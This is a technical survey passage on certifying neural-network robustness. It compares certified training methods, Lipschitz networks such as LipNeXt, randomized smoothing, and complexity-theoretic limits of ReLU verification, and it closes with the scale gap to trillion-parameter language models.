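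Raising the time limit also adds a lot of computing time when a verifier has to check a whole test set. The 2,994 timeouts in Kaulen's original runs on the six CNN-7 networks used about 832 hours of computing, or almost 35 days on one machine. Doubling the limit to 2,000 seconds could add up to another 35 days, and would allow only about one more level of splitting for each unanswered question.

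## Can large networks be trained or designed so that they can be certified?

Researchers can build a network whose robustness is easier to prove instead of building a better verifier. The main methods are training on the bounds the verifier computes, limiting how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, and taking a vote among the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Each method makes proofs easier but reduces accuracy or takes more computing time.

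### Training on interval bounds

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin between the right class and the wrong one. Certified training replaces m with L, the lower bound that interval arithmetic gives for the whole box of allowed images:

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ᴸ)

Suppose an image has a margin of 3, but the intervals only guarantee a lower bound, L, of −2. The ordinary loss is 0.05 and the certified loss is 2.13. Training can reduce the certified loss only by raising L, either by increasing the margin or by narrowing the intervals. Each training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one. The radius usually starts at zero and grows during training to keep the process stable.

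Narrow intervals restrict what a network can compute. In their study of interval bounds, Mao and colleagues proved that the intervals for two linear layers are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output change that output in the same direction. If layers that meet this condition connect 100 inputs to 100 outputs and have no zero weights, the signs of only 199 of the 10,000 input-to-output effects can be chosen freely. This helps explain why networks trained on intervals lose so much accuracy.

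Two newer methods relax the restriction by combining intervals with attacks. SABR attacks the image first, then computes intervals for a small box around the point the attack found. MTL-IBP, the method behind Kaulen's CNN-7 networks, takes a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval loss for the full box. Neither loss is an upper limit on the worst case, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. A sound verifier produces the certificates by checking the finished network.

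In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network, CNN-7, and gave the verifier MN-BaB 1,000 seconds per image. The table's last column is the difference between the previous two.

| Data and radius | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Survived attack | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |
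| | Intervals | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% | 1.95% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial examples | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% | about 36% |
| | Intervals | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% | 0.77% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial examples | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% | about 33% |
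| | Intervals | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% | 0.02% |
| | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% | 0.20% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% | 0.76% |

The zeros for adversarial training come from only the first ten test images, none of which MN-BaB could certify, but the difference between the two methods is still very large. Interval training almost eliminates undecided verdicts, partly by producing a worse classifier. At 2/255, the interval-trained network is robust on about 56% of images. The adversarially trained network could be robust on as many as 72%, though nobody has been able to prove it.

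Ordinary training gives the same network an accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. MTL-IBP therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 points on both datasets at the smaller radii, and by 37 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, accuracy falls only from 99.50% with ordinary training to 99.18% with MTL-IBP, and 98.37% of images are certified.

The more accurate networks also depend more on the verifier. At 2/255, interval bounds alone certify 54.22% of images for the interval-trained network, nearly all of its final total. For the MTL-IBP network they certify 0.62%, and most of the remaining certified images require branch and bound. Between 1.5% and 3.4% of the MTL-IBP network's neurons are unstable, compared with about 1% to 1.3% after interval training. Certifying this network took about 75 hours on one GPU, after 10 hours of training.

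### The best results so far

Results for a single network can be misleading, because each method has settings that trade accuracy for certificates. In their comparison of certified training methods, Kaulen and colleagues searched these settings automatically and kept the networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and certified accuracy. The table shows the highest value of each among the CNN-7 networks they list for comparison with earlier work.

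| Data and radius | Selected for | Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Accuracy | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| | Certificates | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Accuracy | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| | Certificates | Intervals | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Accuracy | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| | Certificates | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |

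At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition beats the best figure in each column by about 1.5 points. At 8/255, however, newer methods have added less than a point to the 34.97% certified accuracy that plain interval training reached in 2021.

These figures are probably somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues, like most of the field, chose their settings using the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with images held out from the training set, the results were worse in nearly every case, although training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because repeated training runs varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points.

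Longer time limits made little difference to which networks were selected as best. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the selection unchanged and reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing training methods that make networks quick to verify, rather than running longer searches to gain a few more certificates.

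### More width helps a little, more depth does not

CNN-7 has over 10 million parameters, so certified training has already gone well beyond toy networks. But making the network larger has brought only small gains. In the experiments of Mao and colleagues, doubling its width changed certified accuracy as follows:

| Data and radius | Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Intervals | 55.85% | 56.18% |
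| | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals | 34.17% | 33.98% |
| | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Intervals | 19.46% | 19.92% |
| | SABR | 21.21% | 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues say that width helps in every setting, but interval training at 8/255 is a small exception. They also note that these gains are about as large as those from several years of progress in training methods.

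With interval training at 2/255, the share of training images that interval bounds could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell as networks got deeper. The extra layers probably required such strong restrictions on the weights that the networks could no longer fit the data. Poor generalisation can't explain the fall, because the networks had trained on these images.

Kaulen and colleagues also compared networks with five, seven and nine layers, and narrow and wide versions of CNN-7. Many of the best combinations of accuracy and certificates came from the wide version, but more than half of the best networks trained with SABR had the standard width. The researchers caution that their 300-second time limit may have favoured smaller networks, which is consistent with Wide CNN-7 timing out more often at 2/255.

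### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Since loose intervals restrict the network so much, training on tighter bounds seems likely to help. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, using a digit classifier at a radius of 0.3. They first measured how much each relaxation could prove about an ordinarily trained network, then trained a new network on each relaxation.

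| Relaxation | Strength on an ordinary network (higher is tighter) | Certified after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with the loosest relaxation produced the most certifiable network. The reason must be that good weights are harder to find when training with a tighter relaxation. If a tighter relaxation can prove everything a looser one can, it can also prove at least as much about the best network for the looser one, so perfect training with the tighter relaxation would produce a network at least as certifiable.

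One cause is that some relaxations make the loss jump. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by zero if the range of its input t extends further below zero than above, and by t if it extends further above. If the range runs from −1.01 to 1, the lower bound is zero everywhere. If a tiny change in the weights makes the range run from −0.99 to 1, the lower bound becomes t, which is −0.99 at the left end. Training follows the slope of the loss, which does not reflect such jumps.

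With CROWN, hBox and CROWN-IBP (R), the loss can jump as the weights change, while interval bounds change continuously. Jovanović and colleagues also found that some relaxations respond to weight changes in a complicated, non-linear way, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to how the loss behaves even nearby. This appears to be the main problem with DeepZ, whose loss does not jump.

Tighter bounds can still help if training uses them carefully. Kaulen and colleagues tuned CROWN-IBP, which combines the two kinds of bounds, and certified 60.94% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for a tuned interval method. The result of Jovanović and colleagues therefore reflects how hard the training problem is, and better training methods can reduce the disadvantage of tighter bounds.

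### A certificate from the margin

Lipschitz networks can be certified without searching for a proof. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves further than its input does. Distance here means the ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, which for a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

For a classifier with 1-Lipschitz scores, the certificate takes four steps:

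1. Change the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most r. The list of scores then also moves by at most r.
2. Suppose the winning score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b. Then a² + b² ≤ r².
3. The sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at r/√2 each, so the margin shrinks by at most √2 × r.
4. If the margin was m, the prediction can't change as long as r < m/√2.

If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.3, the margin is 0.7 and the prediction is safe within a radius of about 0.49. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network. A larger network takes longer to run, but the computation has no cases to split and cannot time out.

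The hard part is making the network 1-Lipschitz. If its scores can move L times as far as its input, the radius shrinks to m/(√2 × L). Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying together the largest stretch of each layer gives a valid L for ordinary feedforward networks, but usually one much larger than necessary. Seven layers that can each stretch a change threefold give L = 3⁷ = 2,187, although the directions of greatest stretch rarely line up across all seven. The overestimate multiplies from layer to layer, as it does with interval bounds.

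Designers can limit the stretch of every layer to 1, which keeps the product of these limits at 1 however deep the network is. But layers that shrink most changes waste the margin. Orthogonal matrices work better because they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length.

### LipNeXt at two billion parameters

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters.

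An ordinary training step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier methods dealt with this by constructing orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices from other parameters throughout training, which is slow. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, so that it stays orthogonal. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A that encodes the update, but for small updates a few terms are enough:

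exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2

In two dimensions, a rotation of 0.03 radians computed this way stretches lengths by only about one part in ten million. These errors build up over many steps, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

An image classifier also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that filters each channel separately preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges.) Such a filter only shifts the channel and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts,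 its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy, trained for radius 1 | Certified at 1 | Accuracy, trained for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% | 45.6% | 35.0% |
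| BRONet | 86 million | – | – | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% | 21.1% | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At a radius of 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 8 points higher than LiResNet's, but LipNeXt is about 40 times as large. At a radius of 36/255, it leads BRONet by 3.6 points, but by only half a point when BRONet also trains on generated images.

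Certifiable networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015 with about 26 million parameters, classifies around 76% of ImageNet images correctly, and the best ordinary models reach about 90%. LipNeXt gets 57% with two billion parameters, and 41% when trained for the larger radius. Training time is less of an obstacle. The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 for BRONet.

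Hu and colleagues also tested LipNeXt at different sizes on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. All the networks in the next table have 32 layers. The second parameter count follows from the width.

| Width | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at radius 1 | Certified share of correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% | 57% |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% | 56% |
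| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% | 57% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% | 58% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% | 58% |

Each doubling of the number of parameters added nearly two points of certified accuracy. The share of correct predictions without a certificate stayed at 42% to 44% as the network grew sixteenfold, so greater size did not make certification fail more often in this series. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy also rose with depth, from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.2% with 32 and 26.8% with 128.

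Larger networks also need enough training data. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated training images, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy.

LipNeXt contains no attention, which most language models use. Attention multiplies quantities that vary with the input, so the larger one of them is, the more a change in the other affects the result. As a result, no single limit on how much attention can amplify a change holds for all inputs. Transformers would need a modified form of attention, or limits on the range of their inputs, before this kind of certificate could apply.

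### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing can use any classifier, including a transformer, without analyzing its internals. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the class with the most votes. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original network's answer.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is more than a half, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

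R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution has a share p of its values below it. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the network gives the winning class everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on that side, the image must lie σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary, and moving it that far produces a tie. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no other shape of region is worse, so the radius holds for every network. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, it is 1.16. With p = 60%, it is only 0.13.

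Nobody knows p exactly, so the method has to estimate it:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies to choose a candidate class.
2. Classify a much larger batch of new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on p that is wrong with a chance of at most, say, 0.1%.
4. Certify the radius for that lower limit if it is above a half, and abstain otherwise.

The chance of error therefore comes from the sampling. Unlike a correct "yes" from PROVERO, a correct smoothing certificate covers every image within the radius. But with an error chance of 0.1%, up to one in a thousand certificates could be false on average.

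Hu and colleagues object that even this uncertainty is unacceptable in security-critical uses, and that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. As a result, most studies have tested at most 1,000 images. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network, but it limits the radius that can be certified. Even if every run gives the same answer, the certified radius is at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 runs, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000, for a 0.1% chance of error.

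More noise extends the radius but makes the images harder to recognise. One solution is to remove the noise before classifying. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with a ResNet-50. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier and certified 71% at the same radius. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 36/255, a radius less than a third as large. Smoothing clearly achieves higher certified accuracy for ℓ2 changes to photographs, but its certificates have a small chance of error and the voting takes extra computation.

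### An image without a certificate is still undecided

An image can be safe at radius 1 even if its certificate reaches only 0.8 or the smoothing vote ends in an abstention, so neither a small margin nor a split vote is a counterexample. The Lipschitz certificate gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image with a different prediction. The true distance is greater wherever the scores change more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Smoothing can also underestimate this distance, because its formula assumes the worst possible network and its estimate of p is deliberately low.

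The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 41.0% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1. The remaining 18.6% are classified correctly but not certified, and each could be either fragile or robust at that radius. Hu and colleagues report no attacks on these images, so we don't know how many are fragile. These images are still undecided, but they don't show up as timeouts because the certificate always takes one run of the network.

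### Balls and boxes

These ℓ2 results aren't directly comparable with the competition's. The robustness properties that Ladner and colleagues describe use boxes. Certified training uses boxes too, at radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255, which also appear in the competition. Lipschitz networks and standard smoothing instead certify a ball, which limits the total ℓ2 change. A ball needs a radius of ε√n to contain a box of radius ε, where n is the number of input values.

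| Ball radius | Largest box inside it, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | Largest box inside it, ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.65 brightness steps | 0.09 steps |
| 108/255 | 1.9 steps | 0.28 steps |
| 0.5 | 2.3 steps | 0.33 steps |
| 1 | 4.6 steps | 0.66 steps |

Neither kind of guarantee is stronger overall. A certificate at radius 1 on ImageNet doesn't cover changing every value by even one brightness step, but it does cover changes that a small box excludes, such as turning one colour value in one pixel from zero to full brightness.

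On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 108/255 contains a box of radius almost 2/255, so results for the two can be roughly compared. LipNeXt certifies 45.9% of images on the ball, or 55.8% with generated training images and 512 million parameters. Certified training reaches about 65% on the box with a far smaller network. But LipNeXt's best version classifies 92.7% of unchanged images correctly, and its certificates also cover the rest of the ball.

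Randomized smoothing does worse when the allowed perturbations form a box, meaning that each pixel value can change by up to a fixed amount. Mao and colleagues compared their CTBENCH networks with an adaptive form of smoothing from 2024. With a limit of 2/255, smoothing certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images, while MTL-IBP, one of the CTBENCH training methods, certified 64.41%. At 8/255, the figures were 14.57% and 35.41%.

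With noise of σ = 0.25 or less, the adaptive method certified nothing at 8/255. The limit on the radius may explain this. A ball that contains this box needs a radius of 1.74, but with σ = 0.25 the standard formula certifies a radius of only 0.95, even when all 100,000 votes agree. On an ImageNet-sized image the same box needs a radius of 12.2, which would require a σ more than three times the full brightness range. Larger images can tolerate more noise when neighbouring pixels carry the same information, but hardly that much if the classifier has to recognise fine detail.

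## Do the trends show a limit of sound verification or of today's tools?

The trends alone can't settle this question, because today's verifiers should leave more questions undecided on larger networks of the same kind whether sound verification has a basic limit or the tools are immature. Under standard assumptions, theory rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on the networks people train.

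### The two arguments

The argument for a limit has four premises:

1. No algorithm can decide every question about every ReLU network in a reasonable time.
2. Fast methods use relaxations, and some looseness remains however well they solve the relaxed problem.
3. Networks that suit a relaxation can't compute everything that other networks can.
4. Useful large networks resemble the hard cases.

The argument that today's tools are to blame has an answer to each:

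1. The worst case says little about trained networks.
2. Complete verifiers can remove the looseness by splitting.
3. For any continuous function, some network that is easy to certify comes as close to it as one likes.
4. Better tools and training will make useful large networks verifiable.

Premises 1 to 3 are mostly mathematical, and the two versions are compatible. The disagreement is over premise 4, a claim about the networks people will build.

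### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether a counterexample exists, and it is in the class NP because running the network quickly checks any proposed counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP.

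Restricting the network or accepting an approximate answer doesn't make verification much easier. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property remains hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any constant factor.

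Proof length is also a limit, and the closest thing to a general limit of sound verification. A counterexample is always short, but a proof that none exists may be long. If NP differs from coNP, as most researchers believe, then every sound proof system leaves some true properties without a proof of polynomial length, and better search can't change that.

But these theorems concern the worst network of each size, and they don't identify which trained networks are hard or how large a network must be before the difficulty matters. Froese and colleagues describe a method that checks every linear piece of a network. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, its running time grows like

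n^(h × d)

For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, this gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, yet α,β-CROWN's proofs typically take about two seconds. Katz and colleagues found such a gap in 2017. Their tool handled all 300 neurons because it could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs during the search, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

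One possible explanation is that the hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which training would never produce. If so, a little random noise should make them easy. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that it doesn't always. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The argument goes like this:

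1. Turn a formula with m clauses into a network whose maximum output is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice leaves unsatisfied.
2. Use formulas in which u is either zero or at least m/10. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard.
3. Set the property's threshold halfway between the two resulting maxima. The true maximum is then at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from the threshold.
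4. Add noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias. On average this moves the output by at most about 0.009m, so the right answer almost never changes.

An exact verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original formulas. The hardness survives the noise, but an adversary still chooses the starting network. Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and evidence for that has to come from experiments.

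### 3-SAT formulas that verifiers could decide

Verifiers can solve some members of this hard class in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark. Its networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, which, according to Ladner and colleagues, have 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable.

Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One way to encode the clause "A or B or not C" is the neuron

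ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false, provided that the inputs are all 0 or 1. Inputs in between would cause trouble. If every input is 0.5, each clause neuron receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and outputs zero, so even a contradictory formula would appear to have a solution. The network therefore has a second output, which can add up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

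over all the inputs. This expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample has to meet that condition as well as satisfy every clause. With v variables and c clauses, this takes c + 2v neurons, the same number as in the benchmark.

An instance of an NP-complete problem can be easy to decide. Four verifiers got all 100 instances right, with about 100 seconds for each, even though a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

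The benchmark's formulas are too small to show that verifiers avoid exponential growth. Dedicated SAT solvers handle random formulas with 100 variables in a fraction of a second but struggle with the hardest ones that have several hundred. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random contradictory formulas with a large enough fixed ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long proofs in resolution, a common form of reasoning. Verifiers can reason in other ways, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Still, a version of SAT ReLU with 1,000 variables would probably leave every current tool with undecided instances. It would also be a good way to measure how running time grows, since the right answers are known at every size.

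### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem, but slower algorithms still can. Researchers derive stronger limits by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time 2^(cn).

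AI models refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI announced an algorithm on October 26, and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as 2 to a power that grows like

n × log log n / √(log n)

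This eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no constant factor, it is 0.97n for a million variables and 0.84n for a trillion. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store, so it gives no gain in practice.

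The refutation removes the support for some lower bounds on verification but not others. The most relevant lower bound comes from Froese and colleagues, who used ETH to show that their method of checking every linear piece is close to the best possible. The table shows how the refutation affects this and related results. In it, d is the number of inputs, n the number of neurons per layer and k the total number of neurons.

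| What no algorithm can do for every ReLU network | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verify it in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Limit the effect of d to a separate factor, with a fixed power of the network's size | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Verify it in time n^(o(d)), at a fixed depth | ETH | Has lost its support |
| Verify it in time 2^(o(k)) | ETH | Has lost its support |

An exponent of o(d) grows more slowly than d. FPT ≠ W[1] is a standard assumption about finding cliques, or groups of mutually connected nodes, in a graph. The assumption has lost the support of ETH, which implies it, but nobody has refuted the assumption itself.

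Slightly different assumptions may restore both lost bounds. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes Szeider's hypothesis about cliques in a grid, which implies that finding a clique of size s in a graph with N nodes takes more than N^(o(s)) time. Froese and colleagues turn the search for a clique of size s into a verification question with s inputs, so their bound should follow from that hypothesis too.

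For the bound in k, the number of neurons, Brunner and colleagues recommend assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which remains plausible. Their theorem, combined with the encoding of SAT as a ReLU network whose size is proportional to the formula's, then rules out a worst-case time of 2^(k^0.99). With 10,000 neurons, the exponent k^0.99 is about 9,120 instead of 10,000, so this weaker bound is hardly more encouraging.

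A fast 3-SAT algorithm would not necessarily give a fast verifier. The encoding above turns formulas into networks, which shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. Using the algorithm for verification would require translating networks into formulas, and the formulas would have to stay small. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) makes this point about a graph problem, for which a fast 3-SAT algorithm was not enough without a new, more compact translation. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists graph problems whose natural translations need about n log n variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to help.

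Neural networks look even worse. Two fully connected layers of 1,000 ReLUs have 2,000 neurons, so there are at most 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons to check. The layers are connected by a million weights, and a straightforward translation into true-or-false variables needs at least one variable for each weight. Even if the new algorithm reduced the exponent to a tenth of the number of variables, the exponent would be at least 100,000, compared with 2,000 for checking every combination.

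### A barrier that better solving can't cross

Relaxations avoid the exponential search but lose precision. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied methods that relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its single input. The tightest convex relaxation of this kind is a triangle, bounded above by the straight line from the earlier worked example and below by the ReLU itself. They showed that many existing methods, including CROWN, are special cases or weaker versions of this framework, and that the dual form of the problem gives the same best bound.

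A network with two inputs, a and b, both between −1 and 1, shows what this means. Let the output be

y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

and let the property be y ≤ 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds. Each neuron's input runs from −2 to 2, and the top of its triangle is (t + 2)/2. At a = 1 and b = 0, both neurons receive 1, and the triangles allow each to output 1.5. The relaxed maximum is therefore 3. A solver that finds this maximum perfectly still can't prove the property, because the looseness is in the relaxed problem itself.

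Salman and colleagues measured the effect on classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Solving the triangle relaxation exactly took over 22 CPU-years. For each image, they compared the radius they could prove robust with the radius at which an attack succeeded. The exact solutions improved only slightly on a much faster method, and the attack radius remained 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proved one. Better solvers for the same relaxation would therefore not have closed the gap.

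A verifier can get past this barrier in at least two ways. One is to use the neuron's separate inputs instead of only their sum. Since a is at most 1, ReLU(a + b) is at most 1 + b, and ReLU(a − b) is at most 1 − b. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation based on this idea. The paper's fast algorithm proved more in tests than the best possible method within the barrier.

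The other way is to split:

- If a + b ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and the triangle limits the second to 2.
- If a + b ≥ 0, the relaxed maximum is still 3, so the verifier splits the second neuron as well.
- If a − b ≥ 0 too, then y = 2a, which is at most 2.
- If a − b ≤ 0 instead, then y = a + b, which is also at most 2.

Splitting lets complete verifiers get past the barrier, and it helps α,β-CROWN prove far more properties than SuperSimple, which never splits. But splitting can take exponential time, especially when the relaxation is loose, so the barrier still matters. The case for a limit is therefore strongest where every fast relaxation is loose and the network is too large for the verifier to split enough times.

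### Exact and nearly exact intervals

A different response is to choose networks on which the relaxation works well. Here too there are theorems on both sides.

Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, interval analysis can't prove some true specification about those points. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) summarise a related result that for some convex functions of one variable made of straight pieces, interval analysis isn't exact on any ReLU network that computes the function. In the earlier worked example, intervals gave the absolute value of x an upper limit of 2 instead of 1. For functions covered by this theorem, rearranging the neurons can't remove such errors completely.

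More advanced relaxations can handle more functions of one variable exactly. But Baader and colleagues found that even the tightest relaxation that treats neurons separately cannot exactly handle simple functions of several variables that are convex and never decrease, such as max(x, y) (the larger of two numbers). A network can compute max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x). For x and y between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

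These results concern exact bounds, which a proof rarely needs. If the true margin is 0.5, a bound that is off by 0.1 still proves the property. Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that nearly exact bounds are always possible in principle. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network stays within that tolerance of the function, and its interval bounds on any box are within the tolerance of the function's true range there. This is consistent with the results on exact bounds, because the error can be made as small as one likes without ever being zero.

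The theorem's construction needs an impractically large network because it places small bumps on a grid that covers the input region. With only ten grid points along each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, the grid has 10³⁰⁷² points. A different construction might need far fewer neurons, so this doesn't prove that a certifiable network has to be so large. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find one of practical size. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt shows that certifiable networks can be large, though they are still less accurate than ordinary ones. It is not yet known how much of that accuracy gap is necessary.

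### From 138 million parameters to a trillion

The largest network in the 2026 competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,200 times as many. Even LipNeXt, which offers a different kind of guarantee, is about 500 times smaller than Kimi K2. The smallest version of GPT-2 is about 8,000 times smaller than Kimi K2, and the certificates researchers have produced for it are not strictly sound.

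The ratio of parameters is only a rough measure of the gap. Kimi K2 is divided into many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token. If the allowed changes can't affect which experts it selects, a verifier can ignore the unselected ones. Otherwise, the verifier must cover every possible selection, and the output may jump where the selection changes.

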